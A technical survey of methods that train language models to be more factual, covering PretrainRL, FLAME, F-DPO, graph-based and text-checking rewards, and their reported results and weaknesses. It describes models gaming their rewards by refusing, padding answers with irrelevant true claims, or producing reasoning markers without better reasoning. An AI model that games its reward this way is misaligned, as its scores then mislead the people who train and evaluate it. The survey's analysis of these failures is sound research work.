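Liu and colleagues start from a common error. If a model's training data includes the fact that Brand A's shoes are red a thousand times as often as the fact that Brand B's shoes are blue, the model may learn that shoes are red regardless of brand. It then gives the wrong answer, red, a high probability for a question about Brand B, and the right answer, blue, a low one.

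PretrainRL's pairs are meant to reverse that order. The chosen answer is the true object of a triple. PretrainRL finds rejected answers with beam search, which collects many of a model's most probable answers instead of just one. It pools the results for each type of question, keeps the 20 most frequent answers, and picks five of them at random to pair with the true one. A rejected answer is therefore one the model often gives to that type of question, such as questions about capitals, but not necessarily to the question in the pair.

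Negatives drawn from the pool may turn out to be true, as made-up negatives may. For PopQA, Liu and colleagues kept only subjects with a single object for the relation, which removes the obvious cases. But a film with one genre in Wikidata may belong to several, so a common genre from the pool could be a true answer labeled as false.

The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{next}}.$$

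The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, is the ordinary next-word loss from pretraining, applied to the question followed by its true answer. It raises the true answer's probability directly, which the DPO loss doesn't do. Liu and colleagues didn't train a separate reward model, so PretrainRL tests the pairs but not the full chain from graph to reward model to policy.

The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The second dataset contains 16,390 Wikidata questions about six relations. "In top 50" is the share of questions whose right answer was among the 50 candidates from beam search.

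| Training | PopQA: correct | PopQA: in top 50 | Wikidata set: correct | Wikidata set: in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 31.6% | 20.7% | 67.0% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 18.1% | 33.8% | 47.5% |
| Further pretraining alone | 30.0% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 79.3% |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7% | 66.4% | 46.2% | 79.0% |

The combination also worked best for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and Llama 3 models on both datasets. Neither part was reliable alone. For example, further pretraining alone lowered Llama 3's PopQA accuracy from 23.7% to 13.4%, while the combination raised it to 50.2%. Larger models gained more, with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 rising from 19.4% to 63.4%.

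These figures seem to measure how many of the taught facts the models remembered. Liu and colleagues trained on about 38,000 PopQA examples, which is close to three copies of all 12,518 questions (37,554), so they apparently kept none for a separate test. Remembering taught facts is a reasonable goal for a method that adds knowledge to a model, but the results don't show whether the model became more accurate about anything else. The failure of DPO alone is also more striking, because it lowered accuracy on the facts in its own training pairs.

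The choice of rejected answers seems to matter too. When Liu and colleagues drew them from the most common answers in the dataset instead of the model's own most likely answers, the 4-billion-parameter model reached only 24.8% on PopQA. This comparison needs some caution because the starting scores printed beside this result are for EntityQuestions, a different dataset.

### Why DPO alone helped on one dataset and hurt on the other

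The DPO loss can fall while the true answer becomes less likely. Suppose training halves the probability of the true answer and cuts the probability of the rejected answer to a hundredth of its starting value. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the difference inside the sigmoid is $0.1 \times (\log 0.5 - \log 0.01)$, or 0.39, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.52. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this decline in the preferred answer's probability **likelihood displacement**.

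*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) shows that when training lowers the probability of a rejected answer, most of the lost probability moves to whichever other answer was already the most likely. In the question about the capital of Arno, the right answer is Florence and the popular wrong one is Rome. Lowering the probability of Rome puts Florence first if Florence was the model's second most likely answer. But if Milan was second and Florence was far down the list, most of the probability goes to Milan, and the model's answer is still wrong.

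Before training, the right answer was among the 50 candidates for 67% of the questions in the Wikidata set but only 32% of those in PopQA. DPO could often move an answer up the list but could do little when the answer wasn't there, which would explain much of the difference in results between the two datasets.

The table also shows that, on both datasets, DPO pushed many right answers out of the top 50 and ranked the remaining ones higher. On PopQA, the ratio of accuracy to the top-50 share rose from about 41% to 54%, which was too little to make up for the lost answers. On the Wikidata set, it rose from 31% to 71%, which more than made up for them.

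The questions may also have helped. About half of those in the Wikidata set ask for a material, a color or a shape, so they have few possible answers. A model could become more accurate just by learning to answer "red" less often, without learning the color of any particular object.

Training shifts more probability to the leading answer when the rejected answer is already unlikely, as a wrong object picked at random from a graph often will be. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues for pushing such answers down less strongly. *DPO-Shift* (2025) links likelihood displacement to pairs whose two answers are similar in meaning, and the two objects in a graph-based pair are usually of the same type, such as two cities. Adding the next-word loss on the true answer, as PretrainRL does, is a simple precaution against both problems.

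### FLAME's warning about unfamiliar facts

In 2024, Lin and colleagues found that training on pairs that favor more accurate answers could make a model much less accurate. Before building their full method, FLAME, they ran a small experiment in which Llama 2 7B wrote biographies. When the model could look up documents, 55.4% of its claims were correct, compared with 39.1% when it could not, so the answers written with documents seemed like good training material.

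Lin and colleagues found that a model became less factual when trained on pairs that favored a biography written with documents over one written without them. They first fine-tuned the model on biographies written with documents, after which 35.7% of its claims were correct. After they trained it with DPO on these pairs, accuracy fell to 23.5%, and false claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. When they instead used pairs of biographies that the model itself had written without documents, ranked by FActScore, accuracy reached 41.6%.

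Lin and colleagues concluded that the documents had supplied facts the model didn't know. From a few hundred biographies, it could learn to write as if it knew thousands of separate facts, but not the facts themselves. Style may also have played a part, since every chosen answer came from one source and every rejected answer from another. Yamamoto and Kawahara have shown that a consistent difference in style can do a lot of damage.

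The full method, FLAME, follows from this experiment. A language model sorts instructions into those that need facts and those that don't. For factual instructions, the fine-tuning examples are the model's own answers instead of human ones. In the DPO stage, the model writes several answers to each factual instruction, and the most and least accurate form a pair. These pairs join a larger set that rewards following instructions well. With Llama 2 70B, FLAME scored 47.9 on biographies, compared with 42.3 for the standard version of the same training.

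Much of that gain came from the fine-tuning stage. On biographies, the model scored 49.5 before DPO, 46.3 after DPO with only the helpfulness pairs, and 47.9 when the factuality pairs were added. The factuality pairs recovered only part of the loss caused by the helpfulness pairs. They helped more on two other sets of factual instructions. On the first, the score rose from 41.4 before DPO to 43.9 with only the helpfulness pairs and 48.7 with both kinds. On the second, it rose from 54.2 to 55.0 with only the helpfulness pairs and 58.9 with both.

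#### Newer tests of the warning

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. Before fine-tuning the model, they asked it five questions about each claim in a set of example answers, and asked each question twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and no more than two got a contradicting one. They then fine-tuned one model on answers that kept only the known factual claims and another on answers that kept only the unknown ones.

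On biographies, the first model scored 69.9 and the second 38.4. Much of the gap comes from refusals, which count as fully correct in this score. The first model refused to write 214 of 500 biographies, and the second refused four. In the biographies they did write, 51.8% of the first model's claims were correct, compared with 39.1% of the second's. But the first model stated fewer true facts in total (2,679 against 3,680). A third model, trained on equal numbers of known and unknown claims, scored 38.7, so training on half unfamiliar facts lowered the score about as much as training only on unfamiliar facts.

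FLAME's own remedy, fine-tuning on the model's unaided answers, did less well. It scored 33.4, slightly below the 34.1 from ordinary fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues point out that a model's own answers can contain errors, which the training then reinforces. Their experiments used fine-tuning without preference pairs, so they support FLAME's explanation but don't test its DPO stage.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, measured how learning new facts affects a model's accuracy on facts it already knows. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on Wikidata facts from EntityQuestions, 8,000 that it knew and 8,000 that it didn't. The model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on known facts left out of the training fell from a peak of 93% to 78%. That accuracy stayed near 96% when they trained the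 model only on known facts.

The damage came mainly from similar names. After learning that an invented town called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning a million new facts lowered the model's score by 39 points when the invented places had realistic names, but by no more than four when they had random codes for names. The entities in a knowledge graph have realistic names, so teaching facts from a graph carries this risk.

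Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about two with self-distillation. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. During the rest of training, they penalized the model for drifting from the copy's predictions. The model still learned nearly as many new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a simpler remedy, adding a small number of known facts late in training.

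#### Does PretrainRL contradict the warning?

PretrainRL taught its models thousands of facts that they couldn't recall, and their accuracy on those facts rose. This is consistent with FLAME's results, which came from asking for biographies of people who weren't in the training data. A model can learn the facts it is taught and become less reliable about others.

The training differed too. FLAME's failed experiment used DPO without the next-word loss, and in PretrainRL, DPO without that loss also failed on PopQA, the dataset with less familiar facts. PretrainRL repeated each PopQA question three times as well, which gave the model a better chance of storing the answer than a single mention in a biography would.

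Liu and colleagues checked for side effects with general tests. MMLU, which covers knowledge of many school and university subjects, barely changed (52.4% to 52.0%). BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8% to 66.1%, although they reported no noticeable decline. Ordinary fine-tuning did far worse, leaving MMLU at 31.8% and grade-school mathematics at 0.5%. But none of these tests covers obscure people and places with names like those in the training data, which is where Kaplan and colleagues found the damage. A test of known Wikidata facts left out of training would show whether the same damage occurred here, and anyone using graph-based pairs should include one.

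### F-DPO: correcting the order of existing pairs

F-DPO starts from an ordinary preference dataset and corrects pairs that rank the less accurate answer higher. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rater who prefers a polished answer naming Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra".

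GPT-4o-mini labels every answer as factual or not. If the chosen answer isn't factual and the rejected one is, a program swaps them. If both have the same label, the original preference stands. The researchers also had a language model rewrite correct answers to include two or three errors, to get more pairs with a clear difference. The final set has 45,000 pairs: 20,000 in which only the chosen answer is factual, 15,000 in which both are, and 10,000 in which neither is.

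The loss adds a margin to the first group. If $d$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, the new loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big),$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 100, which is very large. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a pair with a factual difference starts with a weight of almost exactly 1 instead of one half, and the weight stays above 0.95 until $d$ passes 70. The loss therefore keeps pushing the two answers apart long after the model has them in the right order.

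Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers from 0 to 10, and any answer that scored below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers for four of the models.

| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
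| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Standard DPO on the original preferences raised the rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO beat standard DPO in all seven and beat the untrained model in all but Gemma 2 2B. Swapping labels and adding the margin each helped in most cases. For Qwen2.5 14B, swapping labels alone lowered the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the margin alone to 3.2%, and the two together to 0.8%.

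These numbers probably overstate the gain in factual accuracy. GPT-4o-mini labeled the training data and graded the results, both times without a reference answer, so the models may have learned to write answers that it scores highly. The labeling instructions also counted vague or incomplete answers as not factual. The grades reflected more than facts too, since GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 out of 10 to an answer that complied with a request for help breaking an agency's encryption, and 9 to one that refused.

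Results on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, support this doubt. By the same grader's scores, Qwen3 8B hallucinated in 1.7% of its answers before F-DPO, compared with 42.4% on the researchers' own test. After F-DPO, its AlpacaEval rate was 3.0%. If the model had become five times less likely to state falsehoods, that rate should have fallen. The other models' rates changed by at most two percentage points.

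The best evidence for F-DPO comes from TruthfulQA, which has fixed correct answers. On 500 multiple-choice questions, F-DPO raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 50.0% to 58.5%, while standard DPO lowered it to 47.2%. But this result covers only one model on one test of popular misconceptions.

Nobody seems to have tried it, but a knowledge graph could replace GPT-4o-mini as the source of F-DPO's labels, at least for questions the graph covers. The labels would then come from a source separate from the grader.

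### Five methods on a common test

Most factuality methods report gains on tests their own developers chose. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, from October 2026, reran five of them. Of these, only FLAME trains on preference pairs. FactAlign labels single answers and sentences as good or bad, and the other three (KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH) use reinforcement learning with a reward for each answer. None of the five builds its pairs or rewards from a knowledge graph.

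The researchers first tried to repeat each method's published result in its original setting. The gains below are in points on each method's own measure, so they can't be compared across rows.

| Method | Published gain | Gain in the rerun | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 5.6 | 2.6 | Its answers won 37.7% of helpfulness comparisons, not 51.2% |
| FactAlign | 24.8 | −2.6 | The rerun left out some general training data |
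| KnowRL | 2.6 | 3.7 | The model declined 93% of the questions |
| FactGRPO | 21.2 | 1.1 | The rerun had about a tenth of the training steps |
| FAITH | 1.2 | 0.3 | The model almost never declined to answer |

FLAME's gain in accuracy held up at about half its published size, but its claim of no loss in helpfulness failed. FactAlign's released model, which is larger than the one in the rerun, did beat its starting model by 2.7 points. KnowRL's gain held up only on its own score, which leaves out declined questions. Its released model answered two of 500 questions correctly, compared with nine for its starting model.

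The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the five methods and ran the same four tests, two with short questions and two that asked for long answers. None of the methods clearly improved on the original model. With FLAME, the model answered 3.2% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 3.4% before training, and 42.4% of the TruthfulQA questions, compared with 41.6%. FactGRPO lowered the TruthfulQA score by 18 points and FAITH lowered it by 25. The only statistically significant gain was 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1 on biographies, measured after irrelevant claims were removed.

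#### How answers earned credit without being more factual

FactGRPO's main reward is $S/(1+T)$, where $T$ is the number of claims in an answer and $S$ is the number that evidence supports. An answer whose only claim is true gets 0.5, while an answer with nine true claims and one false one gets 0.82. The reward can therefore favor a longer answer even when it contains more errors.

True but irrelevant claims also count toward the factuality reward. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. This response received a factuality reward of 0.93. When asked about the Japanese artist Kubota Beisen, the model described Japanese art of the period and named other artists. A separate term was supposed to reward relevance, but it could add at most 0.1.

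FAITH trains on questions with short answers, and its biographies shrank from an average of 274 words to three. They had the highest precision in the comparison but only 0.4 supported claims per biography. KnowRL's long answers grew longer, and its precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 28.1%.

Some of the same habits also raise scores on the usual measures. When the researchers counted only relevant claims as correct, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other long-answer test, for every method that still produced long answers. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search had a larger effect, lowering precision by about 20 points and moving FLAME and FactGRPO from below the untrained model to above it.

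The common test also has limits. The researchers trained each method once, on one fairly small model, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters. They also fine-tuned FLAME's version on answers from Llama 2 70B, which breaks FLAME's main rule that a model should learn from its own answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about the method as Lin and colleagues designed it. The test gives stronger evidence that a higher factuality score can come from longer answers, shorter answers or more refusals, so anyone who reports such a score should also report answer length and refusal rate.

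A graph-based score can avoid rewarding irrelevant facts if it checks only the relation in the question. For the Swiss question, a true sentence about the Alps would not raise F1. The medical reward from Jiang and colleagues counts every matching triple, so it is more likely to reward irrelevant facts. It could reward a biography of Diego Suarez that was mostly about gardening if the graph had enough triples about gardens.

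## Is a trained reward model needed if the graph can score answers itself?

The program that scores answers to build preference pairs could also supply the reward for reinforcement learning. The policy would write an answer, the program would check it against the graph, and the resulting score would be the reward. This **direct score** needs no preference pairs or trained reward model.

For a question such as "Which countries border Switzerland?", a reward model is unlikely to do better than a direct score. The program has the list of neighbors, so it always ranks Answer A above Answer C, whereas a reward model needs to have learned that Slovenia isn't on the list. But the program can't score answers to "Why is Switzerland neutral?", because the graph has no reference answer for it. A reward model can score any answer to any question, but some of its scores are wrong, and a policy trained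 on them tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates.

Every question generated from a graph comes with a reference answer, so a separate reward model is worth training only if it helps with questions that didn't come from the graph, or with qualities the graph doesn't measure, such as clarity.

### Diagnoses scored by a medical graph

*RLKGF* (Yan, Tang et al., 2025) scores diagnoses with a medical graph whose triples all have the form (disease, causes, symptom). For each patient, a program finds the symptoms in the question, the diseases linked to them, and the other symptoms of those diseases. It then scores each disease in two ways.

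The first score comes from a random walk that starts at one of the patient's symptoms. At each step, the walk returns to the start with probability 0.3 and otherwise follows a random link. A disease's score is the share of time the walk spends there. Suppose a patient has a cough and a fever, and a tiny graph links pneumonia to both symptoms but enteritis only to fever. A walk from "cough" spends 35% of its time at pneumonia and 6% at enteritis. A walk from "fever" spends 23% at pneumonia and 18% at enteritis. Pneumonia scores higher both times because more routes lead to it.

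For the second score, a small neural network combines each node's numerical description with those of its neighbors, and the program then measures how similar the resulting descriptions of the symptoms and the disease are. The reward is a weighted average of the two scores, with most of the weight on the random-walk score.

Neither score uses a doctor's diagnosis, so the method needs no labels, but it is less exact than checking against a reference answer. When the researchers picked the disease with the highest score, they were right for 68% to 83% of patients, depending on the dataset. For the rest, a wrong diagnosis received the highest reward.

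The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on four Chinese datasets. For "AI feedback", GPT-4o-mini compared answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on its preferences.

| Method | GMD | DXY | MZ | MED-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.6 | 45.3 | 37.9 | 35.5 |
| AI feedback | 67.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 36.0 |
| Graph reward | 71.1 | 73.1 | 62.7 | 38.0 |
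| Fine-tuning on correct diagnoses | 75.5 | 49.5 | 42.5 | 48.2 |
| Highest graph score, no language model | 79.1 | 82.5 | 68.5 | 80.5 |

Across seven small models, the graph reward beat AI feedback from GPT-4o-mini by an average of 5.7 points on GMD, 10.7 on DXY, 8.4 on MZ and 1.2 on MED-D. This is the closest thing to a direct test of this section's question, but GPT-4o-mini was a weak judge, diagnosing only 43% of the DXY patients correctly itself. One model also accounted for half of the average lead on DXY. It reached 69% with the graph reward and 31% with GPT-4o-mini's feedback, but 62% with the larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

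The graph had an advantage, though, because it contained all the links between diseases and symptoms in the data. Yan and colleagues also tried a separate medical graph that had only 53% of DXY's links, and got 52% accuracy. For childhood diarrhea, where that graph had a third of the links, accuracy was 25%.

Fine-tuning on correct diagnoses beat training with the graph reward for all seven models on the two larger datasets, GMD and MED-D, but it transferred poorly. After training on GMD, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 37% on DXY, lower than before training, while the version trained with the graph reward scored 61%.

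The table's last row shows that the graph alone diagnosed patients better than any of the models trained with it, so for this narrow task a hospital could use the graph without a language model. Training a language model makes sense when it also has to do something the graph can't, such as explain a diagnosis, though Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their reward gives little weight to how well an answer reads.

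### Rewards for following a path

Kansal and Jha score the reasoning as well as the answer. Their model reads a multiple-choice medical question, writes out its reasoning $r$ and picks an option. The program knows the graph path $P$ behind the question, and the total reward has two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + R_{\text{path}}.$$

The answer part is 0.1 for the right option and −1 for a wrong one. The path part depends on **coverage**, the share of the words in the path's entity names that also appear in the reasoning:

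$$R_{\text{path}} = \min\big(1.2 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3 \times I,\; 1.5\big).$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the reasoning contains at least two of those words and 0 otherwise. A further penalty lowers the path reward for repetitive text.

Suppose the Louvre question is multiple-choice, with the path from the Louvre to Paris to France. Reasoning that mentions the Louvre and Paris but not France has a coverage of 2/3, so its path reward is 0.8 + 0.3, or 1.1. With the right option, the total is 1.2. The other cases work the same way:

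| Names in the reasoning | Option | Path reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louvre, Paris, France | Right | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Louvre, Paris | Right | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Louvre, Paris, France | Wrong | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| None | Right | 0.0 | 0.1 |

A wrong answer that names everything on the path gets a higher reward than a right answer that names nothing on it. The researchers trained the model using GRPO with only two answers per question. In that setup, GRPO's usual scaling pushes the higher-scoring answer up and the other down by the same amount, regardless of the gap between their rewards. Each question effectively becomes a preference pair in which the wrong answer can be the chosen one.

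Coverage measures word overlap, so a false statement can score as high as a true one. "The Louvre isn't in Paris, and Paris isn't in France" would get a full score. In one of the paper's sample answers, the trained model wrongly writes that a 17-year-old patient is "not yet of childbearing age", and nothing in the reward would penalize this. The path behind that question runs through brain tumors and the drug hydroxycarbamide. The model reached the expected answer without mentioning either, so it didn't follow the path.

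#### Training on short paths and testing on long ones

Kansal and Jha fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 19,660 questions and then used 5,000 more for reinforcement learning. The training questions had paths of one to three hops, while those in the test, ICD-Bench, have two to five. The model answered 83.6% of the test questions correctly, compared with 76.0% for a version fine-tuned on all 24,660 questions without reinforcement learning. The gap was 7.5 points on four-hop questions and 11.1 points on five-hop questions, both longer than any in training.

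The researchers take this as evidence that training with the path reward helps a model learn to combine facts. But they didn't train a 14-billion-parameter model with the answer reward alone, so the gain could come from reinforcement learning in general. The trained model was also most accurate on the longest paths, at 89.3% for five hops. If combining facts were the hard part, accuracy should fall as paths get longer. Perhaps the longer questions contain more clues, and a model trained on thousands of questions in the same style learns to use them.

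The researchers did compare rewards on the 8-billion-parameter version:

| Reward after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.9% |
| Answer only (1 if right, 0 if wrong) | 79.5% |
| Answer only (0.1 if right, −1 if wrong) | 79.5% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Path and answer (1 or 0) | 68.0% |
| Path and answer (0.1 or −1) | 82.2% |
| All four rewards | 55.2% |

The "All four" setup adds two more rewards to the path reward and the 1-or-0 answer reward. One measures how many words the reasoning shares with a reference explanation. The other scores the quality of thinking by counting signs such as numbered lists and words like "first" and "therefore". The model learned to produce those signs without reasoning any better.

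The two versions of "path and answer" scored 14 points apart, which their reward formulas can't explain. GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same question. The reward for a right answer is 1 higher than for a wrong one in the first version and 1.1 higher in the second, so the two should have almost the same effect, as they did without the path reward. Chance or some undescribed difference between the runs probably played a large part in the gap. Kansal and Jha give only one figure for each design, so the 2.7 points that the path reward added to the best answer-only version could also be chance.

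Without fine-tuning, adding the path reward gave lower accuracy than using the answer reward alone at all three data sizes tested. Most of the measured gain came from simply checking the final answer, and a graph can supply that check for any question with a reference answer.

### OCEAN: a small model that imitates the graph

An older method, *OCEAN* (2024), falls between a direct score and a trained reward model. Wu, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 turn paths from Wikidata into short written arguments, each with a question. They gave more weight to paths whose questions GPT-4 could answer reliably, then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a small and already old model, on about 6,000 examples. The fine-tuned model estimates how likely a graph-based argument is to name a given entity next.

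The policy doesn't write new answers during training. It learns from reasoning collected beforehand, which is why the researchers call the method *offline*. Each entity word $e$ in that reasoning contributes

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(e)}{\mu(e)} \log \pi_0(e)$$

to the policy's estimated value, where $\pi_\theta$ is the word's probability under the policy, $\pi_0$ its probability under the starting model, and $\mu$ its probability under the small graph model. For all other words, $\pi_0$ takes the place of $\mu$.

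The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each word can only lower the total, and training raises the total by reducing the probability of the words that lower it most. Suppose the policy and the starting model both give an entity a probability of 0.2. The entity contributes −0.8 if the graph model gives it a probability of 0.4, and −16 if the graph model gives it 0.02. Training therefore most strongly discourages entities to which the graph model gives a low probability, whether or not they are wrong.

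Wu and colleagues trained four language models and tested them on three sets of multi-hop questions. The learned scorer's estimated value rose in all 12 combinations of model and question set, but accuracy, measured with supporting text in the prompt, rose in only five. Changes in accuracy ranged from −2.5 to +3.0 points. A learned score can therefore improve without the answers getting better, even when the scorer learned from a graph.

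### Rewards that check text

Text covers far more facts than any graph, and two recent methods use it to check answers directly.

#### KnowRL

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, had GPT-4o-mini split a model's reasoning into single facts and compare them with Wikipedia. The reward adds three parts:

- The answer part is 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer.
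- The fact part is the share of facts in the reasoning that Wikipedia supports.
- The format part is 1 if the output has the required layout and −1 otherwise.

An answer with chance $p$ of being right earns $2p - (1 - p) = 3p - 1$ points on average from the first part. This is more than the 1 point for refusing only if $p$ is above two thirds.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and tested it on 300 SimpleQA questions. Training reduced wrong answers from 78.0% to 57.7% and raised refusals from 20.3% to 40.7%, but the number of correct answers stayed at five.

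Further tests show that most of the improvement came from the credit for refusing. With only the format and fact parts, 80.7% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% with the format part alone. With only the format and answer parts, 60.7% were wrong, and adding the fact part to these reduced the number of wrong answers by nine out of 300 questions. On a Chinese version of the test, adding the fact part raised the share of wrong answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. When Ren and colleagues changed the reward for refusing from 1 to −1, the improvement on SimpleQA disappeared. The model refused no more often than before training, and 78.7% of its answers were wrong. This fits the criticism in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that the method's gains rely on refusals.

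#### A reward of 1 or 0

The method in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* retrieves web pages and uses a language model to check whether anything in the answer contradicts them. The reward is 0 if the model finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it gets 1, the same as a correct answer.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the policy from always saying "I don't know". As in the derivation of DPO, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. Correct answers and abstentions have the same reward, so the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change, while wrong answers become less likely relative to both.

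Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, answers wrongly 40% of the time, and abstains 10% of the time. If training removes all the wrong answers, the model will be correct 83% of the time and abstain 17% of the time. On a harder question, where it starts with 2% correct answers, 88% wrong answers and 10% abstentions, it will abstain 83% of the time. The model learns to abstain on the questions it usually gets wrong without being told which ones they are.

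The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 follows this pattern. On PopQA, training reduced wrong answers from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the trained model abstained on 55.2% of the questions. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, it was right 20.6% of the time, compared with 20.2% before training, so it hadn't forgotten the facts. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

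In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy had mostly dropped false claims.

The drift penalty has to be strong enough. In one test, a $\beta$ of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and tripling it solved the problem.

The same study compared preference pairs with direct rewards, using one factuality score for both, the share of an answer's claims that web pages support. The researchers made a DPO pair from the most and least factual of eight answers of similar length, and separately used the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. False claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4% with DPO and to 40.6% with the direct reward. But the direct reward also made the model worse at following general instructions, because the model learned to write vague or irrelevant statements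 that were easy to support. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.0 for DPO. The 1-or-0 reward did better on both measures, with 37.5% false claims and an AlpacaEval score of 53.9.

Direct rewards did better than DPO in this comparison, but that doesn't show whether they would also do better than a separate reward model. Some of the advantage probably came from scoring new answers throughout training, which a separate reward model can also do.

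### Comparing the options

| Scorer | Questions it covers | Cost per answer | Ranks style? | Easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or F1 against the graph | Those with a reference answer | Very low, or one judge call if wording varies | No | With F1, guess extra names |
| Word overlap with a path | Those with a known path | Very low | No | Mention the right names in any claim |
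| Language model that checks text | Those with relevant documents | High | Not by design | Say little, or refuse |
| Trained reward model | All | One pass through the model | Yes | Write in a style it overrates |

Checking text takes a lot of computation in total because the policy writes so many answers during training. For the 1-or-0 reward, the researchers ran four copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on eight high-end graphics processors just to check answers, and they had collected up to ten web pages for each question in advance. Their method still scored answers two to four times as fast as one that checks each claim separately. Looking up a list of countries takes almost no computation by comparison. A reward model takes less than a text checker if it is smaller, though someone has to build its training pairs first.

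A strict graph check can also miss good answers. *RANGER* (2026) describes a program that learns to search a graph, and compares two rewards for training it. The first gives a point only if the search ends at a correct entity. For the second, a language model judges whether the answer follows from what the program found, and can give half a point. The second reward can credit a sound inference that doesn't match any edge in the graph, but the judge may also make things up.

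Trained reward models are the only scorers in the table designed to judge style, but their sensitivity to style is also their main weakness. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi et al., 2025) tested six of them on pairs from RM-Bench, where many of the worse answers contain factual errors. The reward models picked the better answer 73% to 83% of the time on the normal pairs. On the hard pairs, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, they picked the better answer only 20% to 35% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were favoring the more elaborate style, not just missing the errors. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be less prone to this.

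A general LLM judge has a similar problem. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, reinforcement learning with a judge's rating of overall quality raised the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 65.4%.

The reward model can score answers about facts missing from the graph, but its training pairs contain no information about those facts.

### Combining a direct score with a reward model

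Since the graph is better at facts and the reward model covers everything else, it makes sense to use both. The simplest way is to add their scores. Peng and colleagues write the total as

$$r(x, y) = \lambda\, r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x, y),$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, each $a_i$ is the result of a check, and $\lambda$ and the $w_i$ are weights, all set to 1. A language model reads the question $x$ and picks the set of checks $A_x$ that apply to it. One check covers facts and another covers instructions such as a word limit. To save time, the fact check looks only at claims on which two answers differ.

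The combined system, with GPT-4o-mini running the checks, picked the better answer in 60% of the hard pairs, compared with 35% for its reward model alone. Without the fact check, the system's average accuracy over normal and hard pairs fell from 73% to 54%. Letting it search the web made it slightly worse, perhaps because the search results contained irrelevant text. A graph lookup could serve as another check and would avoid that irrelevant text for the questions the graph covers. The researchers also trained a model with DPO on pairs chosen by the combined scores, and it did better on several tests than one trained on pairs chosen by the reward model alone.

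A weakness of adding scores is that a reward model's scores have no fixed scale. Under F1, Answer B scores only 0.09 higher than Answer C. If the reward model scores C 0.1 higher than B because C's list looks more complete, the sum favors C despite its false neighbor. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which tests combined rewards on mathematics problems, reports that simply mixing a reward model's scores with a right-or-wrong check works poorly. Its method keeps the reward model's scores within a separate range for each result of the check, so a wrong answer can't outscore a right one. With this method, the reward model could choose between two wordings of Answer A to the Swiss question but couldn't rank C above either.

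This makes errors in the graph more harmful, though. If the graph lacks Liechtenstein, a strict check marks A as wrong, and no score from the reward model can return A to first place. With a simple sum, a reward model that has learned that the border exists could sometimes correct the mistake. Separate ranges are safer for relations that a builder has checked, and a sum may be better for relations that are often incomplete.

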